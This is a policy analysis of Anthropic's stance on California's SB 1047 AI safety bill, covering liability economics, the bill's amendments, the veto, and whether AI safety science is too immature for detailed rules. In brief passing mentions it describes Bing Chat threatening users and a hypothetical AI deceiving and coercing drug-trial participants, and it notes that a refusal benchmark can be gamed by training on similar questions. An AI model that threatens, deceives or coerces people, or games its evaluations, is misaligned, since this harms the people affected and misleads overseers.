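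For a harm of this size, the threat of liability could work well. Say the test costs $3 million and the chance of such an attack without the test is 2%. A company that would lose in court if it skipped the test faces an expected bill of 2% of $600 million, or $12 million. Even if it thinks it has a 50% chance of escaping liability, the expected bill is still $6 million, so it should run the test.

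### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

This reasoning assumes that the developer can pay. Economists call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it can't pay everything it owes. In Shavell's standard analysis, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a person with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. Likewise, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the most the utility can lose is $100 million.

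A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that liability under Anthropic's proposal would give a developer with $5 billion the right incentive to avoid $1 billion of damage, but not $400 billion, because the developer could not pay that much. The commenter concluded that the state has to penalize companies for the risk itself, as it does with unsafe nuclear plants that have not had an accident.

In Shavell's model, a company spends *x* on care, and the chance of an accident that would cause a loss *L* is *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. Society is best off when *x* + *p*(*x*)*L* is as small as possible. A risk-neutral company that must pay for any accident it causes, but has only *y* to lose, will instead minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. When *y* is much smaller than *L*, the company spends too little on care.

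On the commenter's figures, a hypothetical safety measure that costs $100 million and cuts the chance of the $400 billion catastrophe from 3% to 2% would reduce the expected harm by $4 billion, so it is clearly worth buying. Under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, the measure would reduce the company's expected bill by only 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. That is less than the measure costs, so the company wouldn't buy it.

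But Anthropic proposed a standard of reasonable care, which is a form of negligence, so a company that meets it owes nothing. Buying the measure would therefore eliminate the company's entire expected liability of $150 million (3% of $5 billion), so the company now buys it. Shavell found that, in general, limited assets weaken deterrence less under negligence than under strict liability, so the commenter's objection is somewhat overstated.

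This advantage doesn't extend to very expensive precautions. If the same reduction in risk required a delay that cost the company $1 billion, the delay would still be well worth it for society, but the company would risk only $150 million by going ahead. The advantage also depends on courts demanding enough care. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who wants liability to be the main tool of AI governance, argues that negligence law only makes companies adopt well-established safety practices. Under Anthropic's plan, companies would largely establish these practices themselves. If no developer ran the simulated attack on a power company, a company that skipped it would not look careless.

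Deterrence also depends on how likely companies think a catastrophe is. A chief executive who puts the chance at one in a million will expect to pay almost nothing, however large the damages might be. Anthropic thought its approach should appeal to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril", but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

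### Ways to make liability work for larger harms

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for, and proposes punitive damages for near misses. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might deceive and coerce people into taking part, and 100 of them might suffer $100,000 of harm each. If the jury decides that using this system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

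Courts would have to change their rules to allow this, since punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and judges dislike awards many times larger than the actual harm. Weil also concedes that the method works poorly if near misses are unlikely, because a company that expects either no accident or an enormous one would have little reason to fear such awards.

Compulsory insurance would not depend on a near miss, because the developer would pay a premium from the start and would pay more if the insurer thought its models were dangerous. It would also give a say to an insurer that might be more worried than the chief executive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the law has to compel the purchase because a company has no interest in insuring against losses it would never have to pay. It cites strong evidence from environmental liability that limited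 assets affect companies' behavior, and evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. But Shavell showed that insurance can make matters worse. If the insurer can't tell how careful a company is, the premium doesn't reward care, and the company no longer has its own assets at stake.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes following the nuclear industry's model for AI, which combines compulsory insurance with strict but limited liability. Weil rejects that model for AI because it leaves the public to bear losses above the limit. A proposal in Lawfare would make frontier developers share the cost when one of them causes a catastrophe it can't pay for.

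Anthropic's letter contained none of these additions. Its case rested on two of the four factors that Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, uses to choose between lawsuits and regulation. Developers know more about their models than officials do, and a system without a new agency is cheaper to run. Both factors favor liability. The other two are the chance that a company can't pay and the chance that nobody sues it, and for a catastrophe both favor regulation. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and calls tort liability, which lets victims sue for injuries, "actively perverse" in some respects. He is especially concerned because society relies on developers to discover the risks. A company whose test reveals a danger may be producing evidence for a future plaintiff.

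Shavell thought the flaws in each remedy for limited assets were a reason to use several together. The July 3 bill did this to some extent. It combined safety duties with damages and let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying. Anthropic did not object to the rule on affiliated companies. But it asked California to drop most enforcement of the safety duties, and did not propose replacing it with compulsory insurance or minimum asset requirements.

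## The amended SB 1047, the second letter and the veto

On August 15, 2024, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 with amendments that met roughly half of Anthropic's requests. Six days later, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill would probably do more good than harm, but did not ask him to sign it. Newsom vetoed it at the end of September for reasons that had little to do with the clauses Anthropic still disliked.

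### What the legislature changed

Senator Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Anthropic was not the only source of the changes. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, wrote that startups as well as larger companies had objected to the rule on uniform prices. (Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.)

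The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final text that the California Legislature sent to the governor.

| Anthropic's request | Final bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in "reasonable care" | Lists it as one of four relevant factors, along with how the protocol compares with those of similar developers | Adopted |
| Publish a redacted protocol | Same, with an unredacted copy for the Attorney General on request | Adopted |
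| Remove the penalty of perjury | Removed | Adopted |
| Delete the uniform price schedules | Deleted | Adopted |
| Let the state act before harm on three grounds only | Penalties require harm or an imminent risk; injunctions are possible for any violation | Partly adopted |
| Leave the protocol's content to the company | Protocol must satisfy a duty of "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" | Partly adopted |
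| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but the Government Operations Agency takes over its main powers | Partly adopted |
| Require less precise test procedures | Developers record repeatable tests before release, not before training | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion of a model with "full securing" | Mentions neither; courts choose the remedy | Partly adopted |
| Count fine-tuned models only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost | $10 million minimum, no 10% rule | Partly adopted |
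| Protect only direct employees who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Still covers contractors, unpaid advisers and reports of unreasonable risk | Refused, apart from simpler procedures for contractors |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports | 72 hours | Refused |
| Delete the checks on cloud customers | Kept | Refused |
| Narrow the definition of critical harm | Keeps "other grave harms"; no exclusion for military operations | Refused |

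The change to enforcement mattered most. The July bill had made penalties easier to seek than court orders, and the final bill did nearly the opposite. The Attorney General could seek a penalty only if a violation injured someone, led to property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, but could ask for an injunction over any violation. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the state would still have needed a strong case.

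Under the amended bill, the state could seek an injunction before any harm occurred. It could also seek a penalty without a catastrophe, for any violation that damaged someone's property. Two accounts misdescribed the text and made the retreat sound larger than it was. According to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, wrote that even an injunction would have to wait until after an event.

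In one respect, the legislature restricted enforcement more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic wanted the state to be able to act early against a company that published no protocol or lied about the one it had. Under the final bill, such a company would usually have faced an injunction but no civil penalty unless its conduct also caused harm or an imminent risk.

Other amendments made the bill stricter. The final bill moved the start of the yearly audits from 2028 to 2026 and required developers to publish the auditors' reports, with redactions. The Government Operations Agency had until January 2027 to write binding rules for auditors, so the first audits might have taken place without an official standard. A Board of Frontier Models would approve the agency's rules. The amendments expanded the board from five members to nine, none of whom could have a financial interest in a company it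 regulated.

Under the July bill, the developer that skipped its rivals' hacking test, the simulated attack on a power company, risked a penalty of up to $20 million before anything went wrong. Under the final bill, it would face that penalty before any harm only if the state could show an imminent risk. A court could order the company to run the test, but that would only make it do what it should have done already, so the company would lose nothing by skipping the test until somebody noticed. However, an auditor would examine the company every year from 2026 and might well discover the omission.

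### Amodei's letter to the governor

In its August 21 letter, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain of this.

Amodei told Newsom that compliance would probably be feasible for companies like Anthropic, and defended the bill's size thresholds because they largely exempted smaller developers. Some companies still had no safety framework, others were vague about theirs, and no law specifically stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. Amodei thought that requiring companies to have a safety protocol and be honest about it was a major improvement with very little downside. He said the details of the protocol were up to the company, which overstated its freedom, because the Attorney General could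 go to court if the measures it chose fell short of reasonable care.

Amodei's most detailed complaint was about the audits. The Government Operations Agency's safety guidance was not binding, but auditors had to follow its rules. They also had to check compliance with all the safety duties, including the vague duty of reasonable care. If the agency wanted developers to use a particular test, it could therefore tell auditors to look for it, and developers might adopt it to avoid a bad report. Anthropic's best understanding was that this would not happen, and developers were free to ignore an auditor's recommendations. But Amodei worried that poorly designed audits could shift attention away from catastrophic risk.

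He also called the power to seek injunctions a "vector for overreach", though a much narrower one than the original enforcement powers. He listed three requests the legislature had refused: removing the checks on cloud customers, allowing more time for incident reports, and narrowing the whistleblower protections. He thought all these burdens would probably be manageable if the state applied the law with restraint.

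Many readers took this as support. When a company tells a governor that a bill's benefits probably exceed its costs, it is natural to infer that the company wants him to sign. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) and KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* both described Anthropic's position as cautious support.

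But Amodei never said so. He offered the letter to help Newsom decide, and discussed what California should do "regardless of whether or not SB 1047 is adopted". Fortune (2024) noted that he called some framework for frontier AI critical, whether or not it was SB 1047. He also partly blamed opposition to the bill on its supporters, who he said had been slow to remove unnecessary burdens. In July, Anthropic had promised support only if the legislature adopted every amendment, so he was not breaking a promise. The letter has no sentence like "We encourage California to pass it", which Anthropic wrote when it endorsed SB 53 a year later.

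### Where the other developers stood

OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill on the same day. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were matters of national security, and that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them. He said states would weaken the federal effort if they competed for the same scarce experts. Kwon also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He thought states should keep to subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and leave frontier models to the federal government.

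In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Senator Scott Wiener replied that Kwon's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". That is nearly right. Kwon objected to enforcement by state bodies, but never explained why a safety protocol or an audit would work badly. His argument also depended on Congress acting, or at least on federal policy lasting. Amodei agreed that in theory the federal government might be the best place for these rules, but doubted that Congress would pass them in time. Events have supported Amodei. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Kwon had cited, and Congress had still not passed a comparable law when Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked in October 2026.

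Meta objected to the bill's effect on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Kevin McKinley, its state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times that Meta shared Wiener's goals but feared the bill would hurt innovation, especially in open-source AI. A week before the amendments, he called it "a really hard bill to red line and fix". Meta's objection is more serious than OpenAI's, because a developer that has released its model's weights can't withdraw them or monitor how people use them. The bill's shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, but its duty of care also covered modified copies held by other people. Meta declined to comment on the amendments. Google also opposed the bill.

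The main exception was Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who supported the bill on his social network X, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Musk backed the bill more clearly in public than any other leader of a large American developer. Anthropic's support was the next clearest, and its position was closer to Musk's than to OpenAI's.

### Newsom's reasons

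The bill passed the Assembly on August 28 by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate the next day by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of September 29, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose its targets. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous. It also applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. Newsom wanted a law that considered whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also wanted rules based on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

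Newsom's point about small models has some merit. Starting in 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have changed the computing threshold, but not the requirement that training cost more than $100 million. It could therefore never have extended the law to a cheap model built specifically to design viruses. But Newsom used this gap to justify covering no models, when it is a reason to cover more. Mowshowitz criticized the alternative of regulating uses, arguing that a state that lets companies build dangerous systems has no way to enforce restrictions on what people do with them. A novice who asks a general chatbot for help with a weapon isn't using it in a setting that any regulator would have classified as high-risk beforehand.

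Newsom criticized the size thresholds, which Amodei had defended, but did not mention audits, injunctions, whistleblowers or the 72-hour deadline. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, saying a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress failed to act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, and that companies had to adopt safety protocols, which suggests he did not object in general to enforcement before harm.

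Newsom's veto message may not have given all his reasons. On the day the committee amended the bill, eight Democratic members of Congress from California had urged him to veto it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had also criticized it. Their pressure may have influenced him more than the thresholds did.

### Did Anthropic weaken a stronger bill?

The accusation predates the amendments. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Vox that Anthropic was trying to gut the proposed regulator and prevent enforcement until after a catastrophe. He compared this to forbidding the Food and Drug Administration from requiring clinical trials. The Vox article itself accused the company of lobbying to weaken the bill.

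Tegmark was broadly right about what Anthropic had asked for, though he left out the three grounds on which the state could still have acted early. He also suspected a procedural trick. Anthropic's amendments touched on the work of many legislative committees, and he thought each might get another chance to kill the bill. Instead, the bill went from the Appropriations Committee to a vote of the full Assembly in less than two weeks.

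In the published amendments, safety advocates lost most penalties for conduct that had not yet caused harm, a specialized regulator, and the stronger standard of "reasonable assurance". Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, thought the loss of penalties mattered less than it seemed, because lawyers would probably frighten most companies into complying anyway. He was more troubled by Anthropic's reasoning, especially its willingness to let "honest skeptics" of catastrophic risk decline to guard against it. He hoped the company would now back the bill, since its own caution would achieve nothing if other developers were careless.

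Critics on the other side thought the amendments Anthropic had won did too little for everyone else. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that they were "more about optics than substance". He thought they might appease a couple of leading AI companies but did little for universities and open-source developers.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the July bill was strong but had no realistic chance of becoming law, and that the company was trying to turn it into a weaker bill that did. Wiener's conduct gives this some support. He told TechCrunch that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others. But Wiener needed votes and the governor's signature, which gave him a strong incentive to call his concessions reasonable, so his statement is weak evidence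 that they improved the bill.

The defense depended on the amendments winning over people who could decide the outcome. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, thought some of the amendments might make the bill more likely to pass. Samuel Hammond, a think-tank fellow who had opposed the bill, now found it very reasonable, and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, welcomed the amendments. But the organized opposition hardly changed its position. On August 19 the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". OpenAI declared its opposition on August 21, and on August 22 the *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) again urged a veto.

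The votes don't suggest that the bill needed the concessions to pass the legislature either. Pluribus News' *AI 'doomsday' bill survives crucial Calif. test* reports that an earlier version passed the Senate 32 to 1. The amended bill passed 29 to 9. The comparison is imperfect because opponents had campaigned against the bill all summer and might have defeated an unamended version in the Assembly. Still, the final bill got 49 votes there, eight more than it needed. The governor was the real obstacle, because the legislature had not overridden a veto since 1979.

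The critics' case has a similar gap, because Anthropic's lobbying could have deprived California of a stronger law only if Newsom had been willing to sign one. His objection to the final bill's thresholds applied equally to the July bill's, and the July bill gave the state more power over the industry, so he would very probably have vetoed it too. If so, the amendments did the public little harm in 2024. They could still have done harm later if legislators treated the weakened text as the starting point for the next bill.

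Newsom's veto message gives little reason to think that Anthropic could have saved the July bill by backing it without conditions, though nobody can test this. With that backing, a leading developer would have told the governor that strict rules were workable, making it harder for the others to claim otherwise. But Newsom did not argue that large developers would be unable to comply, and Amodei had already assured him that they probably could.

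The August letter almost certainly helped the bill. Without it, Newsom would have heard support from no major developer except Musk's xAI, while OpenAI, Google and Meta told him the bill was a mistake. But the letter was weaker than an endorsement, and it gave a hesitant governor a list of things to worry about. The legislature had already made its concessions, so Anthropic could no longer say it was holding out for a bill that could pass. An explicit request to sign would probably not have changed Newsom's mind, but if Amodei believed what he wrote about the bill's costs and benefits, it would have been worth making.

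## The argument that safety science is too young for detailed rules

In October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic urged governments to act on catastrophic risk within eighteen months. It also warned against inflexible rules, because the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent". It had made the same argument in both its letters on the bill, and this was its main reason for wanting companies to decide what their safety frameworks contain.

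### Eighteen months to act

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* relied mostly on test scores to show urgency. In a year, the best models went from solving about 2% of the real programming problems in a benchmark called SWE-bench to solving 49%. On the hardest section of GPQA, a science test, the top score rose from 38.8% to 77.3% in ten months, not far below the 81.2% that human experts score. Models still gave a would-be weapon maker relatively little help beyond what existing software and the internet offered, but that help was growing rapidly. Anthropic feared that if governments waited, they would end up with hasty laws that slowed progress without preventing disasters.

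The post again called the Responsible Scaling Policy a prototype for regulation. After a year of using the policy, Anthropic wanted a law to provide transparency, incentives and simplicity. Companies would have to publish a similar policy and a risk evaluation for each new generation of models, and others would need some way to check that these were truthful. The law would also have to reward good policies, because otherwise companies "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". It should impose no burdens unrelated to catastrophic risk, because illogical rules could discredit the whole effort.

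Anthropic was more flexible on incentives than it had been in July, when it wanted the state to stay out of the content of a company's protocol. It now listed several possible mechanisms. For example, regulators could name the dangers a policy must address and leave the details to the company, or they could specify the standards a policy must meet. Anthropic said it was not committed to any approach and wanted something that a "critical mass of stakeholders" could support. This made the post easy to agree with, but also consistent with almost any later position, from a pure transparency mandate to a fairly strict standard.

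Anthropic rejected Newsom's alternative of regulating particular uses of AI. It pointed out that it is hard to anticipate how people will use a general chatbot, and that the underlying model is easier to track because training it takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. Anthropic preferred a federal law, with state laws as a backstop if Congress was too slow. When the eighteen months ran out around the end of April 2026, SB 53 was in force in California and there was no comparable federal law.

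### The argument in full

Anthropic never set out its reasoning in one place, but the post and the two letters together amount to this:

1. AI models may soon be able to help cause catastrophes.
2. Nobody yet knows which safeguards are best at preventing them.
3. Detailed rules written now would probably be wrong in places, and would fix bad practice in place.
4. Developers learn what works faster than officials do.
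5. The law should therefore make companies disclose their safety frameworks and give them a reason to make the frameworks effective, but leave the content open.

In August, Anthropic described the "key dilemma of AI regulation" as the problem that rapid progress makes rules urgent but also makes it hard to know what they should require.

### How well the premises hold up

The danger has arrived about as quickly as Anthropic expected. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), produced by the working group that Newsom convened after his veto, noted that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann, Oskar Galeev and colleagues, 2026), whose more than 100 contributors included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, stated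 that by July 2026 several developers had reported that their tests could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. The developers' reports don't prove that the danger exists, but they fall within the one to three years that Amodei gave in August 2024 for serious misuse to become possible.

The claim that nobody knows which safeguards work is true of some practices but much less true of others. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) asked in *From Principles to Rules* how specific a legal requirement could sensibly be for each of nine practices. Five of their answers are directly relevant to safety frameworks.

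| Practice | How specific the law could be in 2024 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling policies | Abstract | Thresholds are new, and experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate for which abilities |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Abstract | No best practices exist, and the right methods differ between models |
| Reporting to the government and the public | Quite specific | The useful categories of information are fairly clear, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
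| Security of model weights | In between | Attacks specific to AI are uncertain, but national security experts know a lot about security |
| Channels for outsiders to report flaws | Relatively specific | Software companies have long experience with them |

Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest for thresholds and tests, which are the core of a scaling policy. It gives much less reason for vague rules on what a company must report or on basic protection against theft.

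The fear that rules would lock in bad practice is plausible, and a Chinese standard for generative AI is an example of the kind of rule Anthropic had in mind. As Hadfield and Clark (2023) describe it in *Regulatory Markets*, the standard requires a developer to prepare at least 500 questions its model should refuse and 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. A developer could pass by training the model on similar questions, and an attacker would still need only one phrasing that works. Hadfield and Clark think the standard's effect on quality and cost remains unknown, so the example doesn't confirm the fear.

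Anthropic told California that safety policies were "wet clay" and that premature detail might lock the industry into poor practices, but the internet's history suggests that poor practices can also become permanent without rules. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the early internet's designers assumed a small, trusted community of users. Researchers were already warning about weak security in 1976. In 1988 a graduate student released a program to count the machines on the network, lost control of it, and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The government responded to individual incidents but did not require structural changes, and the weaknesses persisted after the network became commercial.

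Developers probably learn fastest. Schuett and colleagues agree that developers have the best technical staff and know which techniques draw out their own models' abilities. But a company that knows about a danger may not tell anyone. Bommasani and colleagues write that ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. They stress that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives, but they think developers alone are "simply inadequate" to understand the risks, partly because thousands of outsiders are willing to look for problems that a company's own staff would miss.

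### Broad principles under supervision

Even if all the premises are true, it doesn't follow that companies should choose what their frameworks contain. Schuett and colleagues also assume that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are new, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators have little expertise. Yet they recommend that the law impose broad principles, such as that frontier systems must be safe and secure, and that regulators and outside experts closely oversee how each company meets them. They also say that governments should urgently build expertise and that the requirements should probably become more specific over time.

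They reach a different conclusion because they also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which Anthropic accepted. They further assume that regulators can judge whether a company's practices are adequate before they can write good detailed rules. For example, an inspector may not know how to design a test for biological weapons risk but can still see that a short multiple-choice quiz is a bad test.

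Anthropic objected that state officials had never built a frontier model. That is a real problem for this approach, but it applies at least as much to the judges in Anthropic's own deterrence proposal. If officials know too little to supervise companies, that could be a reason to hire officials who know more. Anthropic had asked California to abolish the office that might have acquired this expertise.

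Supervision under broad principles also has drawbacks, because companies are less certain about what the law requires and the state has to spend more on enforcement. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle the uncertainty, and they say that more detailed rules might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong.

### Companies are guessing too

If nobody knows which safeguards work, a company that writes its own standards is also guessing. Anthropic said there was a substantial risk that the state would "simply be wrong" about how to prevent a catastrophe, but Anthropic runs the same risk, and a developer that has thought less about the problem runs a greater one.

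A defender of Anthropic's approach could reply that ten companies trying ten methods will learn more than ten companies following one official method, and that one company's mistake won't spread to the others. This is a good argument when mistakes are small enough to learn from, but when they could be catastrophic, the public's safety depends on the least careful developer. Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 10% chance of choosing safeguards that fail disastrously. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A single official standard with a 20% chance of failing would be much safer overall, even though it would fail everywhere at once. The state could also make the standard a minimum, leaving companies free to try something better.

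These numbers are invented, and an official standard might be worse than 20%. But the immaturity of the science is not evidence that company standards are safer than official ones. It could equally be a reason to keep a model off the market until somebody knows how to test it, which is close to what Amodei recommended to the Senate in 2023.

### When waiting for evidence becomes a reason to do nothing

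*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from getting it. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could help a plaintiff. And a clean record is weak evidence about disasters that have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine times successfully before it exploded.

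In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco unless "reasonably positive evidence" supported it. Casper and colleagues compare this with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047 partly because its concerns were hypothetical. They cite Newsom's veto as another call for empirical evidence.

This criticism applies more to Newsom than to Anthropic, which wanted a law soon and did not ask for proof of harm first. Casper and colleagues accept part of Anthropic's argument. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI (such as a ban on releasing certain models), from process regulation, which governs how they do it (such as a duty to register those models). In their view, limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. But it is a reason to adopt process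 rules sooner, because they produce the missing knowledge.

Their list of fifteen useful measures only partly matches Anthropic's position. It includes published risk assessments and letting courts compare one developer's documents with another's, both of which Anthropic supported. (None of the seven jurisdictions they examined had the second measure in February 2025.) But the list also includes prompt incident reports, whistleblower protection, and unredacted documents for the authorities, and Anthropic had asked California for longer reporting deadlines, narrower whistleblower protection, and no routine filing with the state. The young state of the science was not a good reason for any of those requests.

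### Rules that came before the science settled

Detailed rules need not be permanent, and several industries have had them while knowledge was still developing. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of California's building codes, which officials keep revising as engineers learn more about earthquakes and fire. The codes specify details down to the height of a stair, and builders still put up houses every day. Pesticide regulators likewise review products they have already approved, and they allow conditional registrations and emergency exemptions so that rules don't cause crop losses.

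Seat belts give Anthropic's critics less support as a precedent. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in all new cars in 1968. Anthropic hoped scaling policies would follow roughly the same path, with a company developing a safeguard and the state then making it compulsory. But the seat belt requirement took nine years, and the car industry opposed it. Bommasani and colleagues think society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

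Regulators improved building codes by trial and error, learning from collapses that were terrible but did limited damage. They can't refine rules against engineered pandemics this way, which weakens all these precedents. That makes early detailed rules more likely to be wrong, as Anthropic says, but it also prevents companies from learning through experience which of their own safeguards would work. Regulators and companies both have to rely on tests and simulations, so the quality of the tests matters more than it does for buildings.

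### Disclosure and "trust but verify"

Compulsory disclosure, Anthropic's fallback, has a mixed record. The first federal regulation of tobacco, in 1966, required a single line on cigarette packs saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line over stronger warnings, and had fought a proposal in South Dakota for a skull and crossbones. They kept casting doubt on the evidence, while the weak federal rule preempted tougher state measures. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary but not enough, and discuss the danger of "transparency washing", in which people pursue disclosure and nothing else changes.

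Disclosure is especially poorly suited to catastrophic risk. A smoker who reads a warning can quit, but someone who might die in an AI-assisted attack gains little from reading a developer's safety framework, because avoiding that company's products won't protect them. Disclosure can help such people only if a government, court, journalist or large customer reads the document and has some power over the company. Anthropic recognized much of this in August 2024, when it wrote that public disapproval was a "very soft incentive" and that the law needed harder ones as well.

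The California group's answer was "trust but verify". It accepted that developers understand their technology best and that the science of evaluation was immature, and it took no position on any particular bill. But it wanted outsiders to be able to check what companies said. Its proposals included:

- public information about a developer's data, safety practices, security, testing before release, and effects on society;
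- legal protection for independent researchers, whom companies' terms of service often threaten with a ban for testing models;
- whistleblower protection that might cover contractors and reports of dangers that break no law;
- a system for reporting harmful incidents after release.

Outside checks are a better answer to immature science than disclosure alone, because they don't depend on the company's honesty. The group's terms for whistleblowers were also much closer to the original SB 1047 than to Anthropic's amendments. But the group did not say what the state should do when a check reveals a serious problem, so a developer could still sell a model that outsiders had found dangerous.

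Critics had accused some members of the group of being too close to the industry. Casper and colleagues had complained that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based policy did not disclose the commercial affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, co-led the California group, and another, Percy Liang, was a senior adviser. Even so, the group rejected the idea that regulators must wait for observed harm, pointing out in its final report that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage.

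### Licensed private regulators

In an August 2024 letter, Anthropic mentioned an option between official rules and company discretion, a system of private regulators with incentives to prevent catastrophes. The letter linked to the proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. The proposal grew out of their earlier *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

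Hadfield and Clark think that governments lack the technical skill to write good rules for AI and that standards written by the industry lack democratic legitimacy. Under their plan, a government chooses an outcome and licenses private firms that can show they achieve it. Every developer has to hire one of these firms, which can set requirements, inspect the company and impose penalties. The firms compete on price and efficiency. To keep them from competing by being lenient, the government audits their results and can revoke their licenses.

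For biological weapons, the government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing firm. A group of experts would license firms whose methods justify high confidence that terrorists could not get significant help from a model the firm had tested. The group would revisit its decisions often and tighten the criteria as the science improved. The imaginary company with the multiple-choice quiz would then have to let a firm attack its model properly. A firm that accepted the quiz instead would risk losing its license.

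This approach addresses several of Anthropic's concerns. The test methods are not in a statute, people with technical experience write them, and a better method can replace a bad one. It is also considerably stricter than disclosure, since every developer must have a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) later drew heavily on the idea, proposing private bodies that would develop standards, evaluations and audits for frontier companies.

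Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators could go easy on the companies that pay them, especially since there are so few frontier developers that losing one client could be very costly. They cite two earlier failures of oversight. Credit rating agencies, private firms that judged the safety of financial products, failed before the 2008 crisis, when they had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money for proper oversight.

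The plan also depends on the government being able to measure results. With self-driving cars, it can count accidents and drop a regulator whose clients have too many. It can't compare testing firms by how many pandemics their clients have caused, because the aim is to prevent any from happening. The expert group would have to judge the quality of the tests directly, which requires the mature science that Anthropic said did not exist. Private regulators might help that science develop, but the government would still need officials who understand it.

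### Two to three years later

In Anthropic's August letter, Amodei said a prescriptive framework could make more sense in perhaps "as little as 2-3 years", a range that began in August 2026, once best practices were better established. He noted that such frameworks often work in mature industries such as aerospace and cars. He also expected serious misuse within perhaps one to three years, so by Anthropic's estimates, dangerous models could arrive up to two years before detailed rules for them.

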